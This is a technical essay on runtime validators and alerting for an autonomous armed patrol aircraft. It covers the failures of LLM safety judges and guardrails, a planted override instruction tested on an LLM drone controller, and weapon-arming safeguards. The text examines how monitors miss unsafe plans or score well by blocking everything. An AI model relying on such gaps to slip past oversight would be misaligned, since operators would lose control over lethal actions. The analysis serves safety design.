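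| Compares the robot's position with forbidden zones | Fails to receive the position and uses the point (0, 0, 0) instead |

The last defect made the safety layer block every command by replacing it with zero. The engineers had placed a forbidden zone around that point, in the middle of the robot's workspace, so the layer always calculated that the arm was inside the zone. The original test counted violations, blocked actions and delay but not completed tasks, so the layer got a nearly perfect score even though it stopped the robot.

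The researchers then gave the layer the arm's real position and deliberately issued unsafe commands. On five one-armed tasks, the layer removed 98% to 100% of violations, but it did so by discarding at least 97.9% of all commands. On the sixth task, which used two arms, the layer monitored only one of them, and 3,973 violations remained. No task succeeded with the layer on, but five of the six never succeeded with it off either, so the share of discarded commands is better evidence against the layer.

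The design documents would not have revealed these problems. A buyer should ask the supplier to demonstrate each safeguard on the software that will run on the vehicle, and to show a normal mission that the validator lets through. If the patrol aircraft's validator held every command, it would also hold the one at minute 42, so a test of that command alone would appear to succeed. The supplier should also compare the position that the validator uses with the vehicle's true position.

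### Fixed rules and learned judges

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* that even a fixed checker that works as described catches only what the engineer thought to check for. Suppose the patrol aircraft may use its searchlight and may circle a harbour, but no rule forbids dazzling a helmsman in a narrow entrance at night. A language model that reviewed the plan might recognise the danger, because its training included a great deal of text about boats, lights and accidents.

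A language model's accuracy as a judge of plans is hard to predict. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right when it reported an error in a robot's plan, but it found only 62% to 68% of the errors. Another judge found 90% when it reviewed one planner's plans. A miss rate measured with one planner may therefore not hold after the developer replaces that planner. Specialised training doesn't reliably help. In Ghafouri's experiment, a medical model did worse than the general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

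A learned judge may also make the same mistakes as the planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. This is the shared-cause problem from the calculation with two checkers, and it means that two excellent models may be less independent than a buyer expects. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines cases in which at least four of five methods for judging phone-operating agents are wrong together, so a majority vote would also be wrong.

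Some designs divide the work between a language model and a conventional program. In Obi and colleagues' design, the model lists possible hazards to the task, the surroundings and the user. Software matches each hazard to a human-written safety template, and a fixed procedure then authorises the task, rejects it or asks a person. The procedure also asks a person if a hazard has no template. But if the model overlooks a hazard, the procedure cannot take it into account and authorises the task by default.

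The judge can also report how much to rely on its answer. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), a learned safety model returns a score with its uncertainty, and a separate governance system adds a measure of how thoroughly people have audited similar cases. Suppose the judge rates the searchlight plan as safe with low uncertainty, but auditors have examined almost no night-time harbour cases. The enforcement layer would still hold the plan. This protects against confident errors in unfamiliar situations, provided the software detects that they are unfamiliar.

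The safest arrangement is probably to let a learned judge add alerts and holds but never cancel one that a fixed rule has imposed. If the judge misses a bad decision, the vehicle is still at least as well protected as it would be by the fixed rules alone. The judge's other errors are false alarms, which can be frequent. Ghafouri's judges flagged 56% of correct cases when they saw only the final answer.

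A judge must also be separate from the planner. The "guardrails" in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) are text that the software adds to the planner's instructions, such as a reminder to check the drones' state again. These can reduce errors, but they rely on the planner to follow them. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a more independent design called SAFER, in which a separate safety model works without the planner's context.

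### Unsafe plans carried out and safe tasks left undone

A trial of a guardrail has to measure its effect on safe plans as well as unsafe ones. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn general safety principles into temporal-logic rules for the current scene, then formally checks the robot's plan against them. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* reports that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 90% to under 2.5%, and its developers report no loss of performance on safe plans.

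Taheri and colleagues found a weakness in this approach when they gave robots long instructions that mixed safe and unsafe tasks. Even a formal check that works correctly can pass an unsafe plan if the language model wrote an incomplete or incorrect rule. In one example, RoboGuard let a robot leave an oven on with its door open. Another guardrail, SafePlan, refused the entire instruction, including a harmless request to put an oven mitt on the counter.

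RuleGraph splits an instruction into tasks and discards the unsafe ones. It then makes a plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans, checking the result at each stage. On 97 instructions that mixed safe and unsafe tasks, it carried out no attacks and completed the safe task in 81 cases (83.5%). On RoboGuard's benchmark, it again carried out no attacks and completed 98.6% of the safe tasks. Blocking every attack in the first test meant leaving the safe task incomplete in 16 cases, which could be serious for a rescue vehicle. Even with no failures in 97 independent trials, the true rate of unsafe execution could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence.

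Evidence from real aircraft is much thinner. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a flight-day test in which a language model received a planted instruction to override the system. It refused within ten seconds, and the drone never armed its motors. This was a single run. The same tests included a more dependable safeguard, a radio switch with which the safety pilot could stop the motors without using the model's server. (Stopping the motors is a reasonable last resort for a small drone in a cage, but not for a large aircraft over a town.)

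### When the rule is right and the object is wrong

RuleGraph receives a list of the objects around the vehicle, and its results depend on that list being correct. In a real vehicle, the list comes from sensors and image-recognition software. Suppose the patrol aircraft must stay at least 150 metres from any boat with people aboard but may descend to 50 metres over an empty one. It finds a drifting boat with two people lying under an awning, but its software labels the boat "empty" with 97% confidence.

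The mission autonomy commands a descent. The validator reads the label, applies the rule correctly and lets the command through. Checking the rule again, or proving that the program implements it, wouldn't help, because the error is in the label. The validator needs its own evidence about the boat:

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A second image model | Catches mistakes peculiar to the first model | Both models see the same awning |
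| A thermal camera | Detects body heat, even at night | The awning may block the heat too |
| A view from the side, at 150 metres | May show the space under the awning | People may be inside a cabin |
| A radio call | A reply from the boat shows that someone is aboard | Silence doesn't show that it is empty |
| An operator looking at the images | May notice signs of life, such as fresh food | The operator may see only the awning |

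A second image model would be the cheapest addition but probably the least independent. It can also make its own mistakes. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail model that looks for hazards in images. In one example, a tea towel was hanging across a microwave door and the model reported a sponge inside.

How much a different sensor helps depends on what caused the original error. Suppose an aircraft encounters 200 occupied boats and its software labels 20 of them "empty". A thermal camera that independently misses one occupied boat in ten would leave about two of those errors uncorrected. But if 12 of the 20 boats have awnings that also block heat, the camera would miss all 12 and about one of the other eight, leaving about 13 errors. A side view would help more in this case because it can see under the awnings that caused those 12 errors.

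All of this evidence must concern the same boat at nearly the same time. If the aircraft photographed one boat from the side and then lost track of it, the validator could combine that picture with another boat's position. Each observation therefore needs a time, a position and an estimate of error, all taken directly from the sensors.

The rule can then refer to evidence instead of a label. The aircraft may descend only if a side view and a thermal image from the last 60 seconds both cover the whole boat and show nobody aboard. A sign of a person from any source stops the descent. If part of the boat is hidden or the sources conflict, the aircraft stays at 150 metres and the validator sends the operator the images, with the hidden areas marked.

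## Holding a weapon safe until its readiness is authorised

The patrol aircraft's weapon passes through several states before it fires, and every change except the last is reversible. A validator therefore has more than one chance to stop an unauthorised engagement, but only if it can identify the weapon's current state and who must authorise the next one.

### Safe, armed, ready and released

Manufacturers and armed services use these words differently, so a specification has to define them. Four states are enough for the patrol aircraft:

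| State | What still prevents firing | Permission to enter it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | At least two barriers, such as a lock and an unpowered firing circuit | None | – |
| Armed | At least one barrier, plus the lack of a release command | The mission commander's, for this phase of the flight | To safe |
| Ready | Only the lack of a release command | A named person's, for area A and 120 seconds | To armed or safe |
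| Released | Nothing | A separate permission for this target | None |

At minute 42 the weapon is safe, and the mission autonomy's command would move it to armed and then to ready. Only steps towards firing need permission, so if the validator loses track of an authorisation, it can make the weapon safe without anyone's permission.

If a weapon becomes ready without permission, one more error is enough to fire it. Suppose one fault sends a stray readiness command on 1 flight in 1,000, and an unrelated fault sends a stray release command equally often. Both happen on about 1 flight in a million, but on a flight where the weapon is already ready, the chance of an accidental shot is 1 in 1,000. If a single bug can send both commands, the chance of an accidental shot may be close to 1 in 1,000 on every flight.

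An unauthorised move to readiness is also a sign that the autonomous system has incorrectly determined what it is authorised to do, and the operator should know this before the system sends an irreversible command. Readiness can also be dangerous in itself. An opponent who notices it may take it as preparation for an attack, and an aircraft that lands with its weapon ready endangers the ground crew.

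### The 2021 safety precepts

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) includes guidance on weapon states. Its precepts are recommendations, and a programme can depart from one if it documents its engineering reasons and the official responsible for accepting the risk approves.

The Department defines a state as a condition of the system or a subsystem, and a mode as a way of operating it, such as training, maintenance or transit. A state is safe if its risk is acceptable for the current mode and environment. The state "weapons armed" is therefore unsafe during transport but safe while the vehicle engages a target. This could confuse an operator who sees "safe" on the screen, so the patrol aircraft should report the weapon's actual state separately from any judgement about risk.

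Operational precepts have the prefix OSP and design precepts the prefix DSP. Some refer to a "control entity", the person or software that a human commander has authorised to control the vehicle.

| Precept | Recommendation | Application to the patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| OSP-2 | Consider the vehicle unsafe until someone or something verifies a safe state | A missing status report counts as unsafe |
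| OSP-3 | Verify the vehicle's state before a task | The validator reads the weapon's state before it passes on a command |
| OSP-4 | Load and energise weapons as late as possible | The firing circuit has no power while the aircraft is only observing |
| OSP-8 | Fire only with human consent, or with the control entity's consent under criteria an operator set or verified | Readiness alone never permits a shot |
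| DSP-2 | Carry out only valid commands from the control entity | The validator holds the command at minute 42 and reports it |
| DSP-4 | Prevent unintended firing, with separate messages to arm and to fire | One stray message can't do both |
| DSP-7 | Change states safely and verifiably, and reject commands that are invalid in the current state | The validator rejects a readiness command during landing |
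| DSP-8 | Provide an abort function that leads to a safe state | The operator can make the weapon safe at any time |
| DSP-14 | Engage only targets that an authorised person has defined | Permission for a target expires |

In DSP-2, the Department describes valid commands as ones the system is "allowed or capable to perform" in its current mode. The aircraft is capable of making its weapon ready at minute 42, so a supplier could read that command as valid, even though a validator is needed to stop it. A note that the system can't violate its rules suggests that the Department didn't intend that reading. A contract should treat a command as valid only if the system is allowed to perform it.

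The Department also coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where a person or program reviews the autonomy's plan. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify the checkpoint even when they can't verify the planner. The checkpoint gives the autonomy a task and compares the resulting plan with limits on time, space and the vehicle's movement. It then authorises the plan or sends it to the operator with the check's results. The Department's example is the runtime assurance design in the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard.

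On the patrol aircraft, a checkpoint just before readiness would find that the plan stays inside area A but that no authorisation is on record. It should block the plan until the operator responds. The precepts don't specify what happens if the checkpoint fails, but DSP-10 recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch or release on its own.

### A physical switch on the operator's side

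One way to make a safety feature independent is to put it outside the vehicle's control. *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), a US patent, describes a remote weapon that can fire only when three signals are present: one enabling autonomous operation, one arming the weapon and one triggering it. The arming signal starts at a physical switch on the operator's control panel and travels through its own channel.

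When the vehicle's software detects a threat and locks on to it, it sends the operator a request for authorisation, which can include still images, the type of threat and a map with the positions of friendly forces. If the operator agrees and arms the weapon, the software checks that it has tracked the same target throughout, that the authorisation arrived in time and that the system's states stayed stable. It sends the trigger signal only after these checks pass.

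This arrangement would stop the command at minute 42, because the mission autonomy couldn't move a switch on the ground, however badly it malfunctioned. The vehicle also measures the state of its arming circuit and reports it, so the operator can see whether the weapon has actually armed. The system continuously checks each channel. A severe fault removes that channel's signal and puts the system in a safe state.

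However, the switch both readies the weapon and approves the shot, because the vehicle's software supplies the trigger signal afterwards. The patrol aircraft's rules keep these two steps separate. A commander who wanted the weapon ready as a precaution, without yet approving an attack, would need another human action before release.

DSP-4 is ambiguous about whether this is acceptable. The Department recommends that "both messages should not originate within" the launching vehicle. This could mean that at least one message must come from outside, in which case the patented design complies. It could also mean that neither may come from the vehicle, in which case the design does not comply if the trigger signal counts as the message to fire. A specification should state which reading it adopts.

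The inventors argue that an error in one unit can't fire the weapon, because at least two other independent units would have to fail in the same short period. They give no test results or failure rates, so a buyer would have to establish that the units are independent. Anyone who can reach a switch can also use it, so the validator still has to check whether the person who used it was on the watch list and whether the aircraft's stance permitted an engagement.

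### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

A switch records that somebody agreed, but not whether they understood what they agreed to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, address this with two connected programs. An "ethical governor" determines during the mission whether a robot may fire, and a "responsibility advisor" is used to brief people before the mission and to handle any attempt to overrule the governor.

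The governor uses two kinds of constraint. Forbidding constraints come from the law of war and rule out certain attacks absolutely. Obligating constraints come from the mission's rules of engagement and define when the robot must use force. The robot may fire only if an obligating constraint applies and no forbidding constraint does, so it doesn't fire at a boat that no rule covers. A validator that refuses unlisted actions has the same default, but it shouldn't adopt obligating constraints, because permission to make a weapon ready doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

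Before a mission, the advisor takes the operator through five steps:

1. It checks the operator's identity, authority and date of training.
2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor presents each obligation in plain language, with related cases, and the operator accepts them one at a time.
4. It presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
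5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility.

The operator can immediately stop the governor from firing, without giving a reason. To overrule the governor's refusal to fire, two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The advisor lists the constraints that the shot would violate, and the operator must acknowledge each one. The advisor then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to omit this kind of override, so that the system can only err by not firing.

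The rule they use to combine the governor's decision with an override has a dangerous property:

| Governor | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| May fire | Off | Can fire |
| May fire | On | Cannot fire |

This is an "exclusive or", so the override reverses the governor's decision. Suppose the operator turns on the override to stop a shot, and a second later the governor detects a civilian boat and withdraws its permission. If an engineer had implemented the table literally and the override was still on, the weapon could fire. Two separate controls would be better, with a stop that always prevents firing and a two-person release that can never cancel a stop.

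Letting a machine block a command may also conflict with the Department's programme precept PSP-5, which recommends that a vehicle never override an authorised human. On the patrol aircraft, there is no conflict if the operator isn't authorised to make the weapon ready, because the validator is enforcing the commander's decision. If the commander gives the order and the validator still blocks it, perhaps because its watch list is out of date, the specification must define which decision prevails.

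Arkin and colleagues had implemented only part of the advisor. They tried it on two missions, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. The first was based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The advisor notified the user that the mission required firing on such targets but that the law prohibited attacks near cultural property. The second was based on a video in which an Apache helicopter pilot was told to kill a wounded man, and the advisor presented the relevant rules about prisoners.

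The experiment confirmed that the program displayed the right rules. It didn't test whether the rules changed anyone's decision, which the researchers left to later experiments. It also didn't test whether the governor could recognise a cemetery, because the scenario supplied that information.

Several critics doubt that anyone can be responsible for what such a weapon does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the law of war requires someone to answer for a possible war crime, and that blaming the commander for an autonomous robot's act would be unjust to both the commander and the victims. Arkin and colleagues reply that the advisor makes responsibility explicit, because named people accept the constraints before the mission. This identifies who will answer for a mistake but doesn't show that they could have prevented it, and blaming them seems unjust if they couldn't.

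Andreas Matthias makes a related objection about machines that learn: if the operator can't predict the machine's behaviour, it is unfair to hold the operator responsible. Arkin and colleagues respond by keeping opaque learning methods out of the governor. Its constraints can change only between missions, and the operator sees every change. That is a good answer for the rules, but the operator still can't predict the errors of learned image recognition, such as the neural networks that typically detect threats in the 2024 patent's design. (Peter Asaro notes that a robot which follows an existing policy enforces that policy's particular morality. Arkin and colleagues accept this and say theirs comes from international conventions.)

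### BAE's governance layer and AULA

More recent proposals put less emphasis on moral reasoning and more on delegated authority. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (September 2026) describes autonomy with fast reflexes, tactical reasoning and longer-term planning. A deterministic governance layer checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geographic limits before the vehicle carries it out.

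The layer would hold the readiness command at minute 42 whichever part of the autonomy produced it. But BAE Systems doesn't name any vehicle that uses the layer or give any test data. Its opening story, in which a team of drones finds a target and waits for a human decision, isn't tied to a real event. The company also doesn't say whether the layer runs on a separate computer, which a buyer would need to know before treating it as an independent validator. Because the layer checks every action, including reflexes, it must be fast enough not to delay a turn away from another aircraft.

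*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which ties each AI system to a legally responsible person and puts that person's instructions into a form that software can apply. A "legal interlock" checks each action before it happens and can allow it, deny it, forward it or escalate it to the responsible person.

For certain types of attack, AULA requires approval from several officers' interlocks, which different people administer. Each interlock contributes part of a digital credential if its check allows the attack, and the attack can proceed only when enough parts are present. One compromised interlock therefore can't authorise an attack by itself. But an interlock can apply a decision that its officer wrote down in advance, so three interlocks can approve an attack without three people having looked at the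 target.

The number of approvals involves a compromise. Suppose there are three interlocks, each of which wrongly allows 1 attack in 100 and is unreachable 5% of the time, and suppose that all these failures are independent:

| Approvals needed | All three wrongly allow, or enough of them do | Enough interlocks reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | About 3 in 100 | 99.99% |
| Two of three | About 3 in 10,000 | 99.3% |
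| Three of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 85.7% |

Requiring approval from all three interlocks gives the lowest rate of wrongful approval, but about one legitimate request in seven would fail because an interlock could not be reached. The rates of wrongful approval would be much higher if all three interlocks used the same incorrect position or list of targets. Blycha and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend using different mechanisms, models and organisations for AULA's safeguards.

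They list empirical validation as an open question and say they intend to use simulation to measure how much the safeguards help. Neither publication reports measurements of how often its design would stop an unauthorised weapon command or hold back a legitimate one, so AULA and BAE's layer are useful mainly as descriptions of what a design could check.

### Why an alert alone comes too late

Suppose the patrol aircraft's validator can only warn the operator, and the weapon becomes ready four seconds after the command at minute 42. The following times are assumed for illustration:

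| Step | Duration | Time since the command |
|---|---|---|
| The validator detects the missing authorisation | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| The alert reaches the operator | 0.6 s | 0.8 s |
| The operator understands it and decides | 5.0 s | 5.8 s |
| The reply reaches the aircraft | 0.6 s | 6.4 s |
| The aircraft carries out the inhibit command | 0.1 s | **6.5 s** |

The operator's decision takes effect 2.5 seconds too late. If returning the weapon to safe takes another three seconds, it will have been ready without permission for 5.5 seconds. A veto wouldn't help, because the weapon would be ready before the operator could exercise it.

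To stop the command in time, the operator would have to decide within 2.5 seconds. Better equipment can't solve this, because the operator's five seconds would be too long even if detection, communication and inhibition were instant.

The validator therefore has to hold the command before requesting authorisation. If it sits in the command path, it blocks the command until the check is complete. If it has to send a separate inhibit command from on board, it can do so 0.3 seconds after the autonomy issues the readiness command, leaving 3.7 seconds to spare. An automatic validator on the ground would need 1.5 seconds, including the link delay.

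While the command is on hold, the weapon does not become ready, whether the operator takes five seconds or five minutes to decide. If they approve, the weapon becomes ready 10.5 seconds after the original command. The check and approval take 6.5 seconds, and the weapon then takes four more to become ready. If a valid authorisation is already on record, the process takes 4.2 seconds.

The precepts call for this kind of analysis but give no figures. Under DSP-7, delays in changing state should not harm safety, and the Department says that a commander needs adequate time to respond. A designer should time each step on the actual system and use slow cases rather than averages, because an operator who responds in five seconds on average will often take longer.

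### When the vehicle has to defend itself

Holding a readiness command does little harm while the aircraft is watching an empty sea, but it could lead to the loss of the aircraft if a missile is approaching. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers about 1,260 metres in the 4.2 seconds it takes to ready the weapon with an authorisation on record, and 3,150 metres in the 10.5 seconds it takes if the operator has to approve readiness first. If the aircraft first detects the missile 2,000 metres away, the weapon can be ready in time only with an authorisation on record. Aiming and firing would take more time.

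Armed forces already accept automatic fire from defensive systems such as Phalanx. But *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) concludes from the record of these systems that they need safeguards against firing too early, killing friendly forces or civilians, and causing unintended escalation.

The value of a faster response depends on what the vehicle is protecting. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot has no need to plead self-defence and can put civilian lives ahead of its own survival. If the patrol aircraft is alone, its commander might rather lose it than risk shooting down an airliner, although an enemy could recover sensitive equipment from the wreckage. If the aircraft is protecting a ship's crew, a slower response could kill people. The Department's precept PSP-7 recommends putting the safety of personnel first, even if the vehicle is destroyed.

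A commander can reduce the delay by authorising defensive readiness in advance. For example, the authorisation might cover incoming missiles within five kilometres of the ship for the next 30 minutes, with a limit on the number of engagements. OSP-8 also permits advance authorisation of firing, as long as an operator has set or verified the criteria. The validator then checks the criteria in 0.2 seconds without waiting for a reply.

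The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) pointed out that, without direct human control, a weapon might reach a target that is no longer hostile. A long advance authorisation increases this risk. The validator can measure an object's speed and course, but a friendly jet returning to the ship may closely resemble a missile in both. The authorisation should therefore lapse when a friendly or civilian aircraft enters the area, and the weapon should return to safe until the commander renews the authorisation.

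## Alerting the operator, and acting when no one answers

A commander can renew a lapsed authorisation only after learning that it has lapsed, and a held command waits until somebody notices it. Holding the readiness command at minute 42 gives the operator time to think, but the operator still needs an alert that is easy to notice and understand. The designer must also decide what the vehicle does if nobody answers.

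### Which violations should interrupt the operator

Many of the most detailed requirements for alerts were written for aircraft cockpits. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a rule for transport aircraft, sorts alerts into three levels. A warning is for a condition the crew must notice and respond to immediately. A caution is for one they must notice immediately but can respond to later. An advisory is for one they should know about and may have to respond to later. The rule doesn't cover ground stations for uncrewed vehicles, but the levels transfer well because they depend on how soon a person has to act.

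By these definitions, the held command at minute 42 is only a caution. The operator needs to know at once that the mission autonomy tried to make the weapon ready, but the weapon stays safe in the meantime. If the weapon becomes ready without permission, that is a warning.

| Event | Level | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ready without a valid authorisation | Warning | Operator and mission commander |
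| The validator holds a readiness command | Caution | Operator, and the duty officer, who can authorise it |
| A ready weapon's authorisation expires in 20 seconds | Caution | Operator and duty officer |
| The validator can't read the authorisation record | Caution | Operator and maintenance staff |
| The validator corrects the aircraft's course by two degrees | Advisory | Operator |
| A command passes every rule | None, log only | Investigators, if they need it |

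The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which the agency still lists as active guidance, advises against alerts for conditions the crew doesn't need to know about. In its example, the crew may not need an alert when a sensor fails if several others measure the same thing, but they do need one if it was the only sensor. Similarly, the validator can log the loss of one of three position sources without alerting the operator. It should send an alert if it loses the last source that is independent of the mission autonomy, because its boundary checks would then depend on the software they are supposed to check.

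An event can also matter at one point in a mission and not at another. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, describe software they built at SRI International, a research institute in California, that alerts a team's supervisor. One version was for Army units with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and another was for a handful of ground and air robots. The software compares incoming reports with the team's plan. It can report that a robot is late or out of position, or predict that one that keeps falling behind will miss a later deadline.

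Wilkins and colleagues separate rules of engagement and other standing policies from the plan, partly because they often need different monitoring methods. An operator's screen should keep them separate too. A vehicle that reaches a waypoint late has departed from its plan without breaking a rule. At minute 42, the vehicle may have broken a rule while following its plan, if the plan included readiness at that time. A display of plan deviations would then show the mission on schedule.

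They also distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert, which takes into account the disruption to the person interrupted. An alert about a missed photograph has little value while the operator is dealing with an engine fire. An alert can be valuable even if it contains nothing new, for example when it reminds the operator of a fact that matters to the next decision. The notice that an authorisation expires in 20 seconds is one such reminder.

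The researchers couldn't calculate these values exactly because much of the relevant knowledge is in experts' heads, so the software estimates them. It then sorts alerts into priority levels, four in the Army version and three in the version for robots. Letting users adjust the thresholds is sensible for alerts about late waypoints, but a validator shouldn't let an operator turn off alerts about weapon readiness.

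Experts in the two fields judged fewer than 10% of the alerts to be unwanted, which is a good result for a system that handles so much data. But the figure covers only alerts that people received, so software that missed half of the real problems could achieve it too.

### Sound, colour and position

Under the FAA's rule, warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow. Advisories can be any colour except red or green, because green usually means all is well. The rule also limits using red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. This is a problem for a military ground station, whose maps usually show hostile forces in red. The designer can keep a strip of the screen free of map symbols and put the alerts there.

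Cockpit guidance collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) calls for one tone for all master warnings and another for all master cautions. The FAA also advises playing only one sound at a time, and interrupting it only for a more urgent alert that can't wait. When the crew has only seconds to respond, the alert should have its own voice message or sound, such as the "pull up" command for an aircraft close to the ground. A weapon readied without authorisation probably justifies a voice message as well.

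Audible alerts become more important as one person supervises more vehicles, because an operator with six aircraft may be watching the video from only one of them. The FAA's *Alarms, audio, and voice communications* (2003) requires an audio alarm for dangerous conditions on equipment that people don't regularly monitor.

The U.S. Department of Transportation guidance also places alerts that need immediate awareness in the pilot's primary field of view. Some may be up to 35 degrees from straight ahead if they are accompanied by a unique tone or by a master light within 15 degrees. For an operator sitting 70 cm from a flat screen, 15 degrees is about 19 cm from the point straight ahead, and 35 degrees is about 49 cm. A 24-inch monitor is 53 cm wide, so an alert shown only at the centre of a second monitor placed flat beside it would be outside both limits.

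The operator also needs to see what happens after pressing a button. The Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012) requires a message to the user if a computer's response will take more than one second. With a link delay of 0.6 seconds each way, the patrol aircraft can't confirm an instruction in less than 1.2 seconds. The screen should show "sent" at first and "confirmed" only when the aircraft's reply arrives. (This requirement comes from revision G of the standard. The Department has since issued revision H, so a contract should cite that one.)

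### What an alert should contain

The cockpit rule requires enough information for the crew to identify the condition and determine what to do. For a validator, this means the action, the rule it breaks, the evidence, whether the validator is holding the action, the time left and the operator's choices. Here are two alerts for minute 42:

| Part | Poor alert | Good alert |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Red, with a continuous beep | Amber, with the caution tone |
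| Action | "Payload anomaly" | "Patrol 1: command to make weapon READY" |
| Rule | "Constraint 17" | "Requires an authorisation no more than 120 seconds old" |
| Evidence | – | "No authorisation on record. Record read at 42:00" |
| Status | – | "Command HELD. Weapon measured SAFE at 42:01" |
| Time left | – | "Command lapses at 44:00. If no answer, weapon stays safe" |
| Choices | "OK" | "Reject command", "Ask duty officer", "Show camera" |

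The red alert signals that the operator must respond immediately, but the situation doesn't require it. If every held command produces the same alert, operators will have no way to recognise when the weapon is actually ready.

"Payload anomaly" could equally describe a dirty camera lens. It also suggests a hardware fault, when the problem is the decision to ready a working weapon. "Constraint 17" is useful to an engineer, but the operator would have to look it up. Wilkins and colleagues recommend a short alert that a person can judge at a glance, with more detail available on request. The rule's number belongs in that detail.

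The evidence matters because the validator would hold the command in at least three situations, and the poor alert would be the same in all of them. If nobody has authorised readiness, the operator should find out why the autonomy tried to ready the weapon. If an authorisation expired ten seconds ago, the duty officer may only have to renew it. If the validator can't read the record, someone needs to repair the connection.

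Without the status line, the operator can't tell whether the weapon is about to become ready, so they might end the whole flight to be safe. The good alert reports both the hold and the weapon's measured state, because a faulty switch could leave the weapon ready even though the validator blocked the command.

The two-minute limit is an assumption, but a held command needs some time limit. If the duty officer approved the command at minute 50 and the validator then released it, the weapon would become ready in a situation that may have changed. It is safer to discard the old command and make the autonomy issue a new one. Telling the operator what will happen if they don't answer also removes the pressure to answer quickly.

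The worst part of the poor alert is the "OK" button. One operator might press it to mean "I have seen this" and another to mean "go ahead". The good alert has no approval button, because the operator of the patrol aircraft can't authorise readiness. The duty officer's version would have one, next to the camera images.

### Repeated alerts and acknowledgement

If the mission autonomy repeats its command every two seconds, a simple validator will produce 30 alerts in a minute. Wilkins and colleagues found that cascades of alerts were a common problem as events moved further from the plan. FAA guidance allows designers to combine several alerts with the same cause into a single higher-level alert. On the patrol aircraft, the screen can keep one alert and update it to "30 attempts since 42:00" without sounding the tone again.

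The validator should group alerts only if they concern the same vehicle, action and rule. If the weapon's state changes, or the aircraft also leaves area A, the operator needs a new alert with its own sound. Grouping can also reveal a pattern. If six aircraft try to make their weapons ready in the same second, one alert that lists all six suggests a faulty update or an attack much more clearly than six separate alerts.

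In a cockpit, the crew can acknowledge a warning or caution and silence its attention-getting part, unless that part has to be continuous. The rule also requires the aircraft to remove an alert when its condition no longer exists. This works for an overheating engine that cools down but doesn't quite suit a validator. If the autonomy withdrew its readiness command after two seconds, the alert could disappear before the operator looked up, and nobody would know that the autonomy had tried to make the weapon ready. When a command is withdrawn, the validator should stop the tone and remove the amber colour but leave an entry such as "attempted at 42:00, withdrawn at 42:02" until the operator acknowledges it.

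The log should record acknowledgements and decisions separately. It should also show when the alert left the aircraft, when it appeared on the screen, who acknowledged it, who decided, and what evidence they could see. For example, if an alert spent 40 seconds in transit and the operator answered five seconds after it appeared, an investigator should examine the radio link, not the operator.

The FAA requires a way to silence an alarm that sounds because the alerting system has failed, if the alarm interferes with flying the aircraft. The crew must not be able to use this control by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert has been silenced. A validator's specification should also state that silencing an alert never releases a held command.

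The FAA also advises designers to look for any single failure that could disable both a function and its alert, such as a fault in a radio that the mission autonomy and the validator share.

### Choosing between consent and veto

If the operator doesn't answer an alert, an action that requires the operator's consent doesn't happen, while one that the operator can only veto goes ahead. Requiring consent is therefore better when a wrong action would be lethal or irreversible. A veto is reasonable when people can easily undo a mistake, such as a drone moving to the wrong search sector.

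A veto can be attractive when time is short because the vehicle doesn't have to wait for a reply. It works only if the operator's answer can arrive before the action takes effect, so it can't protect the readiness command.

The number of vehicles also matters. In the table below, each vehicle sends the operator six requests an hour, at random moments, and each request takes 30 seconds to decide. If *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that requests take up, the average wait before the operator starts on a new request is 30*ρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*)) seconds. The last column assumes that actions go ahead after 60 seconds and that the operator reviews every request in order, including those whose actions have already gone ahead.

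| Vehicles | Share of operator's time | Average wait | Actions that go ahead before the review is finished, under veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.8 s | 0.1% |
| 6 | 30% | 6 s | 6% |
| 12 | 60% | 23 s | 27% |
| 18 | 90% | 135 s | 75% |

With 18 vehicles, the average wait under consent is longer than the 120 seconds an authorisation lasts. People will notice this problem because vehicles will be circling while they wait for answers. Under veto, three-quarters of the actions go ahead before the operator has finished checking them, but the mission appears to be running smoothly.

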